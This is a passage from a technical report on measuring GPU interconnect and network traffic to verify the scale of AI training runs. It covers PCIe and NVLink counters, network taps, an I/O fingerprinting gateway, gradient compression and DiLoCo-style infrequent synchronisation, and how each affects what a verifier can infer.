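NVLink usually reaches no further than the server, or the rack in a GB200 NVL72, so data bound for the scale-out network normally leaves the GPU over PCIe. Nvidia's *GPUDirect RDMA* describes a direct PCIe path between a GPU and another device, such as a network card or storage adapter. The network card can then read the GPU's memory directly, which works over both InfiniBand and Ethernet according to Nvidia's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*. Without this feature, the data first goes into host memory (the server's main memory, attached to the CPU), and the network card fetches it from there. The extra copy doesn't change the GPU's own byte count, because the data leaves the GPU once either way.

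Where a GPU connects to Nvidia's own CPU by NVLink-C2C, data can cross that link into host memory and then leave through a network card. Nvidia (2025) also documents a direct PCIe path from a Blackwell GPU to a ConnectX-8 card on its Grace Blackwell platform, so a meter on such a system needs to cover both paths.

Data can also pass between machines through storage. Large clusters usually keep their files on separate storage servers, so one machine can read what another machine's GPU has written.

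| Route | Counters that should include the bytes | Counters that miss them |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink to another GPU | GPU's NVLink counters; NVLink switch ports | PCIe, NVLink-C2C, network cards |
| PCIe directly to a network card | GPU's PCIe counters; network card; network switch | NVLink, NVLink-C2C |
| PCIe into host memory, then a network card | GPU's PCIe counters; network card; network switch | NVLink, NVLink-C2C |
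| NVLink-C2C into host memory, then a network card | GPU's C2C counters; network card; network switch | NVLink, GPU's PCIe counters |
| PCIe or NVLink-C2C to storage | GPU's counters for that link; network counters if the storage is on another machine | NVLink |

CPU counters are a poor substitute for GPU counters because a direct transfer between a GPU and a network card on the same PCIe switch can bypass the CPU.

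In common designs, a meter that covers only NVLink misses all the traffic between servers. In Meta's 405B run, this traffic was only about 8% of the bytes each GPU sent, but it included all the gradient traffic.

Some servers have no NVLink. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) trained models on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. The GPUs were connected by PCIe within each server and by 100-gigabit Ethernet between servers, so an NVLink meter would have recorded no traffic.

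### What the slower route costs

PCIe is much slower than NVLink, which gives developers a reason to keep their important traffic on NVLink, though they may not. The table shows each link's rated speed in one direction and the time it would need to send 12.7 gigabytes, which is one GPU's gradient traffic for one step of the 405B run.

| GPU | NVLink | PCIe | Time over NVLink | Time over PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
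| A100 | 300 GB/s | 32 GB/s | 0.04 s | 0.40 s |
| H100 | 450 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 0.03 s | 0.20 s |
| B200 | 900 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 0.01 s | 0.20 s |
| B300 | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 0.01 s | 0.10 s |

(Published comparisons often exaggerate the gap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put PCIe on their A100s at about a twentieth of NVLink's speed, but their NVLink figure of 600 GB/s adds both directions together and their PCIe figure doesn't. The like-for-like ratio is about nine to one.)

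On an H100, the gradient takes seven times as long to send over PCIe as over NVLink. A 400-gigabit network port is even slower and would take about 0.25 seconds. But a step in Meta's run took about six seconds, so the transfer would take up only 4% of the step even if the GPUs did nothing else in the meantime. The slower route is fast enough for gradients, and developers use it routinely.

Each of Meta's GPUs sent about 237 gigabytes of tensor traffic per step. Sending that much takes half a second over NVLink and 3.7 seconds over PCIe, and the GPU would spend most of those 3.7 seconds waiting. A verifier can therefore expect heavy tensor traffic to stay on NVLink where a server has it, but can't expect the same of gradients.

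Host memory is no longer always slow to reach. On Nvidia's Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell systems, NVLink-C2C carries 450 GB/s in each direction, as much as the H100's NVLink, so the network card is the bottleneck.

### Why PCIe bytes are hard to interpret

Adding a PCIe meter captures the missing traffic but also counts other traffic that shares the link. Nvidia notes that its PCIe counts include copies from the GPU to the host. The count of bytes sent combines copies that stay in host memory with those that a network card sends on.

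Some of this extra traffic, such as training data, is too small to matter. Training data mostly flows into the GPU, so it adds little to the count of bytes sent. Text is also compact. At four bytes per token, the 131,072 tokens that each of Meta's replicas processed per step take up about half a megabyte.

Checkpoints, which are saved so that a run can restart after a failure, leave the GPU. With a common optimizer, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 350 megabytes per GPU if the 405B model were spread evenly over 16,384 GPUs. Saving one every 100 steps would add an average of 3.5 megabytes per GPU to the 12.7 gigabytes of gradient traffic in each step.

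Offloaded optimizer state is a much bigger problem. Developers who are short of GPU memory can keep the optimizer state in host memory and let the CPU update the parameters. If a single GPU trains the 1-billion-parameter model this way, each step it sends its 2-gigabyte gradient to the host and receives 2 gigabytes of new parameters. If two GPUs in different servers train the same model together in a ring, without offloading, each GPU also sends and receives 2 gigabytes per step. Apart from small overheads, the PCIe counters would show the same totals for the GPU working alone as for each GPU in the distributed run.

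Serving can also produce large PCIe counts. Some serving software moves the keys and values from earlier text into host memory or storage so the model doesn't have to recompute them. For the 405B model, a prompt of 131,072 tokens generates about 68 gigabytes of keys and values. Split over eight GPUs, that is 8.5 gigabytes each, not far below the gradient traffic for a training step.

On a server without NVLink, the GPUs also exchange data with each other over PCIe. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used PCIe counters to measure traffic within each server. But their cluster had no GPUDirect RDMA, so gradients sent to the other server also had to cross PCIe into host memory, and the counters presumably included them.

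### Counting at every exit and comparing the totals

The simplest remedy is to add up the bytes sent over every link out of the chip (NVLink, PCIe and, where present, NVLink-C2C). The sum is an upper limit on what the GPU could have sent to other accelerators. That could be enough to clear an owner whose total is very low. A high total proves little, because the traffic may be offloading to host memory.

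The verifier can narrow this down by comparing the GPUs' byte counts with the network cards'. In the two cases above, the network card would record almost no traffic for the lone GPU and 2 gigabytes per step for each GPU in the pair. For a whole server, the verifier can add up what the GPUs sent over PCIe and subtract what the network cards sent. A large remainder suggests that the data stayed in the server.

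Even honestly reported totals won't always match. With an offloaded optimizer, the CPU can send updated parameters to other servers, so the network cards may send data that no GPU sent in that form. A card can also forward data from one machine to the next without fetching it from the GPU. A mismatch gives the verifier a reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence of cheating by itself.

The comparison also depends on a full list of the network connections. A server may have separate network cards for compute, storage and ordinary management. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed protocol, the owner has to attest that the monitoring software covers every link between servers and that nobody has altered its readings. In the weakest version, the verifier relies on the owner's statement alone.

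### Taps on the cables

With a network tap, a verifier doesn't have to rely on the owner's counters. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) examines where verifiers could install taps and what they would cost. On optical cables, a passive splitter can divert 5% or 10% of the light to the verifier's equipment and let the rest continue. The percentages below give the price of the tap hardware as a share of the cost of the whole data centre. They exclude the physical security needed to stop someone from running a cable around the tap.

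| Place | What crosses it | Estimated hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Users' requests, answers, remote administration | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Models, training data, checkpoints | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical levels of the compute network | Gradients and activations passing between servers or racks | 0.2–1.5% |

Hardware for the edge is cheap because little data crosses it. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s serving a model at full capacity would send their users about 0.8 gigabits per second, most of it formatting around the generated words. Scaled to 200,000 GPUs and multiplied by 100 as a safety margin, this traffic would require about $885,000 of hardware, for a data centre that cost around $9.3 billion.

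Links between groups of 256 GPUs could carry about 205 terabits per second per group. Storing all of that would be impossible, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre and having an optical switch connect one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to the recording equipment. This would capture about 0.01% of the traffic. The parts would cost about $25,000 for 256 GPUs worth some $12 million, or about 0.2% of the GPUs' value. Tapping lower levels of the network could cost up to 1.5%, because the owner may also have to replace the optics.

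Cankaya wants the samples for their contents, so that a verifier can check a captured gradient against the declared training run. Random sampling should also work fairly well for estimating volume. Training repeats much the same traffic at every step, so a tap that moved between fibres for several weeks could probably estimate the total closely. Sampling would be less reliable for short, rare exchanges.

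Encryption can make a tap's recordings useless to a verifier, particularly if the keys never leave the chip, but the tap can still count the encrypted bytes. An external tap would also keep counting when confidential computing had disabled the GPU's counters.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) goes further than counting traffic. It proposes a gateway through which all data entering or leaving a data centre would have to pass. The gateway hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the owner to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the owner can check that no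 secrets are leaking. The gateway also rewrites certain packet headers and releases packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to hide messages in the headers or the timing.

So far, Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated this design in software, at about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could send up to 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that existing hardware already performs the individual tasks at high speed. In their worst case, the hard drives needed to store a year of outgoing data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

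The largest remaining weakness is that an owner could hide data in the models' answers. Repeating a calculation doesn't always give exactly the same output, so the checks have to tolerate small differences, and the data could be hidden in those. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The scheme also assumes that guards and sensors rule out any other connection to the outside.

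A gateway at the edge of a building is little help in measuring the size of a training run inside, because the gradients never reach it. It would be more useful for a run split between several sites, because the gradients would have to cross each site's edge. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, states that monitoring training requires either a perimeter that may have to enclose the entire cluster or taps on the compute and storage networks within it. Cankaya also doubts that totals such as training FLOP are enough to catch covert development, so these designs collect evidence about individual workloads. The same objection would apply to a byte total.

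### What engineers have built, and what remains unsolved

Physical taps for AI verification exist as prototypes, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit to Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is creating a pilot with taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s, in which other hardware repeats some of the work to check it. Tapping is a mature technology outside AI. For example, the German stock exchange used 60 devices to tap and timestamp its trading traffic, according to Cankaya.

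It isn't yet clear whether the fastest optical links would still work reliably if some of their light were diverted. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some links already received much less light than others, and expects diverting 10% of the light to raise the failure rate noticeably. The supply of optical switches is another obstacle. One switch per 256 GPUs would mean about 58,600 switches for the world's present stock of AI chips, which Cankaya puts at the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Manufacturers made about 10,000 switches in 2023.

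Copper cables are even harder to tap, because nobody can split an electrical signal passively. A tap would have to receive and retransmit the signal, adding about 60 nanoseconds of delay. Otherwise, the switch manufacturer would have to build in a monitoring port. Nvidia's NVL72 racks use copper for NVLink, and larger copper-linked systems are on the way. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya warns that a frontier training run could fit inside one, so its traffic would never cross a tap on the links between pods. A verifier would still depend on counters in the accelerators and switches to measure traffic that stays inside such a system.

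## Compressed and low-precision communication

Even with a meter on every link, a verifier learns only how many bytes were sent. To convert that into a parameter count, the verifier must know how many bytes the developer sends per parameter. The calculations so far have mostly assumed two, but developers can change this by choosing another number format or compressing the gradient. In controlled experiments with small models, researchers have reduced it from two bytes to about a thirtieth of a byte with almost no damage to the model.

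### Four, two or one byte per value

FP32 stores a number in four bytes. BF16 uses two, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the number's rough size) and seven for the digits. It covers about the same range as FP32 but keeps only two or three significant figures. FP8 uses one byte, and a common version has four bits for the exponent and three for the digits.

Low-precision formats are riskiest when numbers are added. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1. If 100 accelerators in a ring each add 0.003 to a partial sum of 1, the result is still 1 instead of 1.3. The simplest protection is to send and add gradients in FP32.

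Meta ran the gradient reduce-scatter for Llama 3 in FP32, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, so the earlier estimate of 12.7 gigabytes of gradient traffic per GPU per step for the 405B model is too low. At four bytes per value, the reduce-scatter alone accounts for 12.7 gigabytes. The all-gather of updated parameters probably used BF16, though Meta doesn't say so, and in that case it adds another 6.3 gigabytes. Each GPU's total would then be about 19 gigabytes per step, or 18 petabytes over the run instead of 12.

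A verifier who measured this traffic and assumed two bytes per value would estimate the training compute at 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 50% too high. Their estimate of q, the number of tokens per replica per step, from the ratio of tensor to gradient traffic would be about 87,000 instead of 131,000.

Other developers have since moved to two bytes. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes the system that ByteDance uses for most of its large mixture-of-experts training, including a run of several months on more than 10,000 GPUs. Each GPU accumulates its gradient in FP32 and converts it to BF16 once, for sending. The GPUs exchange segments directly and add them up in FP32, so no partial sum is ever rounded to BF16. This halved the gradient traffic, and the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter test model was nearly identical to the FP32 version. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token,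 so lower is better.)

*DeepSeek-V4* and *Motif 3* (2026) describe much the same arrangement, but FP32 is still in use. *SS-HSDP* (2026), a November paper on sharded training, compares two communication methods in the same system, one that keeps gradients in BF16 and one that keeps them in FP32, so a verifier can't safely assume either format.

One-byte communication is common for activations but much less so for gradients. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes using 8 bits for part of the expert traffic discussed earlier, but keeping the gradients accumulated over a batch in FP32. ByteDance has also tried FP8 for tensor-parallel traffic. Cutting the precision alone made the loss drift from that of the BF16 run, but giving small groups of values their own scale factors fixed this. A verifier converting tensor-parallel traffic into compute therefore also has to know the number format.

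Summing gradients in FP8 can also produce a value larger than the format can hold. *AGoQ* (2026) avoids this by having GPUs exchange FP8 segments, convert them to FP32 for the addition, and convert the result back to FP8 before distributing it.

In *GeoFP8*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 8-bit gradients on Llama-style models with 300 million and 600 million parameters. Gradient traffic fell by 75% compared with FP32, and the loss stayed reasonably close. However, with a standard FP8 method, the larger model matched the FP32 version's scores on only 4 of 14 tasks. BF16 matched them on only 7, so some of the mismatch is probably noise. The researchers' method rescales the gradient in the most vulnerable layers before rounding. In a one-step test, this reduced the rounding error from 5.3% to about 1.7%.

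Developers can also use lossless compression. *ZipCCL* (Lin, Pan et al., 2026) exploits the fact that most values in training traffic have similar exponents. For normally distributed numbers, the seven most common BF16 exponents cover about 97% of cases, so a three-bit code can usually replace the eight-bit exponent, cutting each value from 16 bits to about 11 on average. In the expert traffic of a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, the compression ratio was 1.33 and rose during training. For a verifier, the resulting error is small but awkward, because the number of bytes per value would drift over the run.

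### Three ways to send much less

Suppose a gradient has four entries, (0.82, −0.05, 0.11, −0.43), which take up 128 bits in FP32.

Quantization rounds each entry to one of a few levels. With the four levels −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the gradient becomes (0.6, −0.2, 0.2, −0.6). Two bits are enough to identify each entry's level, so the message shrinks to 8 bits plus a short table of the levels.

Sparsification sends only some of a gradient's entries, usually the largest. If a gradient has four entries and the largest is 0.82, keeping only that entry means sending its value in 32 bits and its position in two. The receiver treats the other three as zero. Real gradients have billions of entries, so each position takes more bits, sometimes more than the value itself.

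Low-rank approximation uses the fact that the gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and that a few patterns often account for much of it. Take this one:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

Suppose a gradient matrix has the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9). Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the sender can transmit that row and the multiples 2, 1 and 3, which is six numbers instead of nine. The receiver multiplies them to recover the matrix. Real gradients rarely fit one such pattern exactly, so the sender approximates them with a sum of a few patterns and accepts some error. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, four patterns take 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 512-fold reduction.

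In 2014, 1-bit SGD applied gradient quantization to speech recognition. Deep Gradient Compression sent only the largest gradient entries in 2017, and PowerSGD used low-rank approximation in 2019. CocktailSGD combined several methods in 2023 and reached 117-fold compression, but it was fine-tuning pretrained models, which is an easier test than training a language model from scratch.

### Error feedback

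Discarding most of each gradient would normally harm training. Error feedback prevents much of the harm by storing what the sender left out and adding it to the next gradient.

In the four-entry example, the sender transmits 0.82 and keeps (0, −0.05, 0.11, −0.43). If the next gradient is (0.10, −0.05, 0.12, −0.45), the sender adds it to what it kept and gets (0.10, −0.10, 0.23, −0.88). It then sends −0.88, which includes the −0.43 left over from the first round. A small entry that keeps the same sign builds up until it is large enough to send. Much of the information missing from a compressed message therefore arrives in later ones. The same method works for rounding errors from quantization.

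### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo combines sparsification, two-bit quantization and error feedback. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) tested it on a 512-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens with eight replicas. Each replica trains alone for 15 steps and then sends a compressed version of the total change in its parameters. DiLoCo synchronises equally rarely but sends every entry of that change, while DeMo sends a compressed message at every step.

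| Method | Share of entries sent | Size of each message | Synchronisations | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 16-bit | 100% | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 8-bit | 0.78% | 10.0 MB | 2,445 | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit | 0.78% | 5.5 MB | 163 | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, 2-bit | 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.70 |

At 3.12%, SparseLoCo's messages were 59 times smaller than uncompressed ones, and the loss was only 0.01 higher. SparseLoCo also did better than DiLoCo, so compression didn't reduce quality at this synchronisation rate. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the stored errors act like momentum, a running average of past updates that DiLoCo uses to improve training. DeMo did worse, but it also uses a different optimizer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compressing every step.

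Using one bit per value instead of two raised the loss to 4.79, which means that training largely failed. Sending random entries instead of the largest gave a loss of 2.98. The gap between compressed and uncompressed training also widened with more replicas. Sending the same 3.12% of entries gave a loss of 2.74 with 16 replicas and 2.77 with 32, while the uncompressed loss stayed at 2.69. In the largest controlled comparison, a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas reached a loss of 2.36 when sending 6.25% of the entries, compared with 2.34 without compression.

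### Covenant-72B

In the largest test so far, participants trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, earning rewards through a blockchain for the compute they contributed. Up to 20 replicas took part at a time, typically with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs each. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SparseLoCo compressed the messages by a factor of more than 146.

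That factor follows from the settings. SparseLoCo divides each weight matrix into blocks of 4,096 entries, and in this run it kept the largest 64 in each. Every kept entry took two bits for its value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits per block. An uncompressed block would take 131,072 bits in FP32, 146 times as many, or 65,536 bits in BF16, 73 times as many. Positions account for 768 of the 896 bits, and better coding could shrink them further. Lidin and colleagues put the theoretical minimum at about 7.4 bits per position, but found that getting close to it added too much overhead.

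Nobody trained the same model without compression, so the evidence on quality is indirect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, while LLaMA-2-70B and K2, two older models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, scored 65.6% and 65.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored lower than both. It had less training data than either, but its MMLU score was only 62.5% before a short final stage on higher-quality data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons aren't fully controlled. The run shows that heavy compression can produce a reasonable 72-billion-parameter model, but not how much better the model would have been without it. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold.

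The reduction in traffic differs from the compression ratio. The replicas choose different entries, so the sum of their messages is much less sparse than any single message. Instead of exchanging sums, each replica in Covenant-72B uploaded its own message of about 2 gigabytes to cloud storage and downloaded all the others. The table compares this method with an ordinary ring for one synchronisation among 20 replicas.

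| Per replica | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed BF16 ring | 276 GB | 276 GB |
| Compressed, through cloud storage | 2 GB | 38 GB |
| Compressed, passed round a ring | 38 GB | 38 GB |

Sent bytes fell 139-fold, but received bytes fell only about sevenfold. Received bytes also grow with the number of replicas, unlike in an ordinary all-reduce. If the replicas passed the messages around a ring without merging them, beyond about 146 replicas they would send more bytes than without compression. A verifier who suspects compression should therefore read the counters for both sent and received bytes.

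### Why fast clusters rarely compress this much

Heavy compression has usually not been worthwhile in data centres. *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared it with well-optimised uncompressed training in more than 200 setups and found it faster in only six. *Is Network the Bottleneck of Distributed Training?* (2020) simulated an image model and found that tenfold compression was enough on a 10-gigabit network, while compression did little at 100 gigabits. Some published gains also depend on a weak baseline. *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) argues that a compression method should have to beat 16-bit communication, not 32-bit.

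More recent results are similar. Wang and colleagues cut gradient traffic by 75% on 64 GPUs, but training time fell by only 7.6%. Lin and colleagues found that general-purpose GPU compressors took more time to run than they saved, although their own lossless method made training up to 18% faster. They also consider lossy methods risky for expensive runs, because the effect on the finished model is hard to predict.

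In Meta's run, sending even the corrected 19 gigabytes of gradients at full port speed would have taken only about 6% of each step, so eliminating the transfer could have saved no more than that.

A legal limit based on bytes would give developers who wanted to stay below it a reason to use compression even if training became slower. They might also have to use slow links, where compression is worthwhile even without a limit. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres if nothing restricts them, but expect countries that secretly break an agreement to spread their training out. The rarity of heavy compression in today's clusters is therefore weak evidence of what developers would do once their traffic was metered.

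The main deterrent to 100-fold compression would be the risk of harming the model, since no published experiment has tested it on a frontier-scale run. I doubt this would do much to deter a determined state, which could try the method on smaller models first.

 Compression of this kind also leaves tensor-parallel traffic alone, and that made up most of the bytes in Meta's run.

### What an unknown compression ratio does to the estimate

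Suppose a verifier knows that a replica sends one copy of its update at each synchronisation, and the meter shows 2 gigabytes each time. The model size this implies depends entirely on how the developer encoded the update.

| Encoding | Bytes per parameter | Model size implied by 2 GB |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 | 0.5 billion |
| BF16 | 2 | 1 billion |
| FP8 | 1 | 2 billion |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 0.034 | 60 billion |
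| SparseLoCo, Covenant-72B settings | 0.027 | 73 billion |

The same measured byte volume fits both the 1-billion-parameter model in the running example and Covenant-72B. If the compression ratio r is unknown, the model size is uncertain by the same factor, and so is any estimate of training compute based on gradient bytes. Compression also makes one earlier correction less likely to apply, because today's switches can't sum messages in these compressed forms.

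The first row of the table gives a fairly safe minimum, since developers have little reason to use more than four bytes per value. The maximum is much harder to determine. Sarfi and colleagues found that quality suffered when replicas sent only about 0.05% of the entries, so r can't increase indefinitely. But the best setting changed with the number of replicas and the time between synchronisations. A low reading therefore can't show that a model is small unless the verifier also knows the encoding. A network tap that captured the contents of the traffic could reveal the encoding if the owner hadn't encrypted the traffic.

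## Training methods that synchronise rarely

Besides compressing messages, developers can send fewer of them by letting each replica train alone for many steps between exchanges. In SparseLoCo, replicas trained alone for 15 steps at a time. In DiLoCo, the method it builds on, they usually did so for 500. Exchanging data once every 100 steps instead of every step cuts gradient traffic 100-fold, and any saving from compression multiplies that reduction.

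### From local SGD to DiLoCo

Ordinary data parallelism keeps all replicas identical by combining their gradients at every step. In local SGD (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the most basic training algorithm), each replica updates its own copy of the model for H steps, so the copies diverge. All replicas then switch to the average of their parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) traces periodic averaging back to at least 2010. The technique later became the basis of federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train a shared model without handing over their data.

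DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", adapts the idea to language models. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2023. One round goes as follows:

1. All replicas start with the same parameters.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. It sends nothing to the other replicas.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result, called the outer gradient, has one number per parameter, like an ordinary gradient.
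4. The replicas average their outer gradients, for example with an all-reduce.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, uses this average to update the parameters from the start of the round.
6. Every replica takes the updated parameters and begins the next round. It keeps the running averages of its inner optimizer.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is a decrease of 0.08, so local SGD would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer scales the average change by a learning rate and adds momentum, a share of the movement from earlier rounds. With a learning rate of 0.8 and momentum of 0.9, the first round moves the parameter by 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. If the second round has the same average change, the optimizer adds 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 from the first round and moves the parameter by 0.8 × (0.08 + 0.072) ≈ 0.122. DiLoCo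 uses a variant called Nesterov momentum, which gives different numbers. Momentum enlarges movements that persist from round to round and mostly cancels those that keep changing direction. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, this made the original DiLoCo much better than plain averaging.

### The same run with 10,000 times fewer bytes

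An outer gradient is as long as an ordinary gradient, but the replicas exchange only S/H of them over a run of S steps. If they also compress each one by a factor of r, each accelerator sends

2(d − 1)/d × N × b/m × S/(H × r) bytes.

The compute per gradient byte rises from about 3q/b to 3qHr/b. A verifier must now estimate the product of q, H and r, when q alone, the number of tokens per replica per step, was already hard to estimate.

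Gradient accumulation can reduce traffic in the same way, but a developer who sums the gradients from 100 batches before each update soon exceeds the critical batch size and wastes data. A DiLoCo replica updates its own parameters at every inner step, so it mostly avoids this problem.

In the running example, 16 accelerators each hold a full replica of the 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows what happens if they train on the same data for the same 20,000 steps, and what a verifier would infer by assuming ordinary synchronisation.

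| Synchronisation | Sent by each accelerator | Actual compute (FLOP) | Inferred compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 75 TB | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| H = 100 | 750 GB | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| H = 100, r = 100 | 7.5 GB | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^16 |

In the last row, each accelerator sends less over the whole run than four copies of the finished model would take up.

This case is extreme because these accelerators exchange only gradients. In a larger run, most of the traffic is inside each replica, where DiLoCo changes nothing. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B at eight sites with 2,048 GPUs each, each site would have held 16 of the run's 128 replicas. Those 16 could have combined their gradients at every step over the site's own network and acted as a single DiLoCo replica, so only the exchanges between sites would have become rare.

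| Sent by one GPU over the run | Every step | H = 100 | H = 100, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor traffic, inside a server | 220 PB | 220 PB | 220 PB |
| Pipeline traffic, inside a site | 8 PB | 8 PB | 8 PB |
| Gradients, inside a site | 11 PB | 11 PB | 11 PB |
| Gradients or outer gradients, to other sites | 640 TB | 6.4 TB | 64 GB |

Traffic between sites, in the last row, falls 10,000-fold, but the GPU's total falls by only about 0.3%. Meters on every GPU would therefore still show heavy traffic at each of the eight sites, while meters on the cables between sites would show almost no traffic. At six seconds per step, each site would send the others an average of 1.9 terabits per second with ordinary synchronisation, 19 gigabits per second with H = 100, and, with compression as well, 190 megabits per second, which a good office internet connection can carry.

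(The 10,000-fold figure assumes that sums of messages compress as well as single messages. If they don't, each site could send one compressed message and download the other seven, as the replicas in Covenant-72B did. It would then receive seven times as many bytes as it sent.)

### What it does to the model

Synchronising rarely is useful to a developer only if the model still performs well. The original DiLoCo study used small models and usually synchronised them every 500 inner steps, though it also tested intervals from 50 to 2,000. DiLoCo matched ordinary training at predicting web text with up to eight replicas, according to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025).

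Charles and colleagues (2025) later studied how DiLoCo scales and found that it improves relative to ordinary training as models grow, and outperforms it in some settings. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, take this as a sign that such methods might keep up as training runs get larger. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) accepts that DiLoCo can match ordinary training on a fixed compute budget, but says that the savings make the replicas' work combine less well.

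The best controlled comparison at larger sizes comes from the Google team. Decoupled DiLoCo splits a run among several "learners", each a smaller data-parallel job like one of the eight sites above. The team trained models at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and trained each size once with ordinary data parallelism and once with eight learners and H = 24. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

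| Parameters | Text, ordinary | Text, eight learners | Images, ordinary | Images, eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Decoupled DiLoCo describes the two methods as matching at every size. The text results support this, but on images ordinary training was ahead all three times, by up to two points. More data seems to help. When the 2-billion-parameter model was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 26 billion, the eight learners were slightly ahead on both text and images. The method also worked for mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters.

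Results get worse with more learners. The 2-billion-parameter model scored between 36.8 and 37.6 on images with 2, 4 and 8 learners, but 33.6 with 16. One reason is that the outer gradients of different learners point in almost unrelated directions. The average of 16 such gradients of equal length is only a quarter as long, so the model moves too little. The team therefore averages lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5.

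The drawback of a larger H is that DiLoCo replicas can drift further apart. In a simplified mathematical setting, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues show that the average squared distance between two replicas is at most 2η²σ²H, where η is the inner learning rate and σ² measures the noise in the gradients. Doubling the number of inner steps doubles this bound, although a lower learning rate can offset the increase. The formula doesn't determine how much drift is too much, so the limit on H has to be found by experiment.

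In one of those experiments, DiLoCo produced a much worse chatbot than ordinary training. Acker and colleagues added it to nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of making a chatbot. They trained a 550-million-parameter model with eight replicas and H = 100, which cut communication about 100-fold. The pretrained model scored 0.179 on a general benchmark, compared with 0.207 for ordinary training. The gap grew much wider after the later stages, which teach the model to hold conversations and follow instructions. On a combined chat benchmark, the ordinary model scored 0.119 and the DiLoCo model 0.016. Switching to ordinary synchronisation after pretraining didn't help; that version scored 0.014. Acker and colleagues suspect that the replicas' internal representations drift apart in a way that later training can't repair.

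The Google team found nothing of the kind. It gave its 5-billion-parameter models the same further training and compared them again.

| Test | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| GMMLU (several languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 23.8 | 35.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The team points out that the nanochat version was already behind at the end of pretraining, and argues that later stages don't close such a gap. I find this more plausible than DiLoCo itself causing permanent damage. The Google models were about nine times larger, were trained on a trillion tokens, and synchronised about four times as often. But the team's explanation does mean that someone who uses DiLoCo without tuning it well could get a poor model and not discover this until late.

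### Getting rid of the burst

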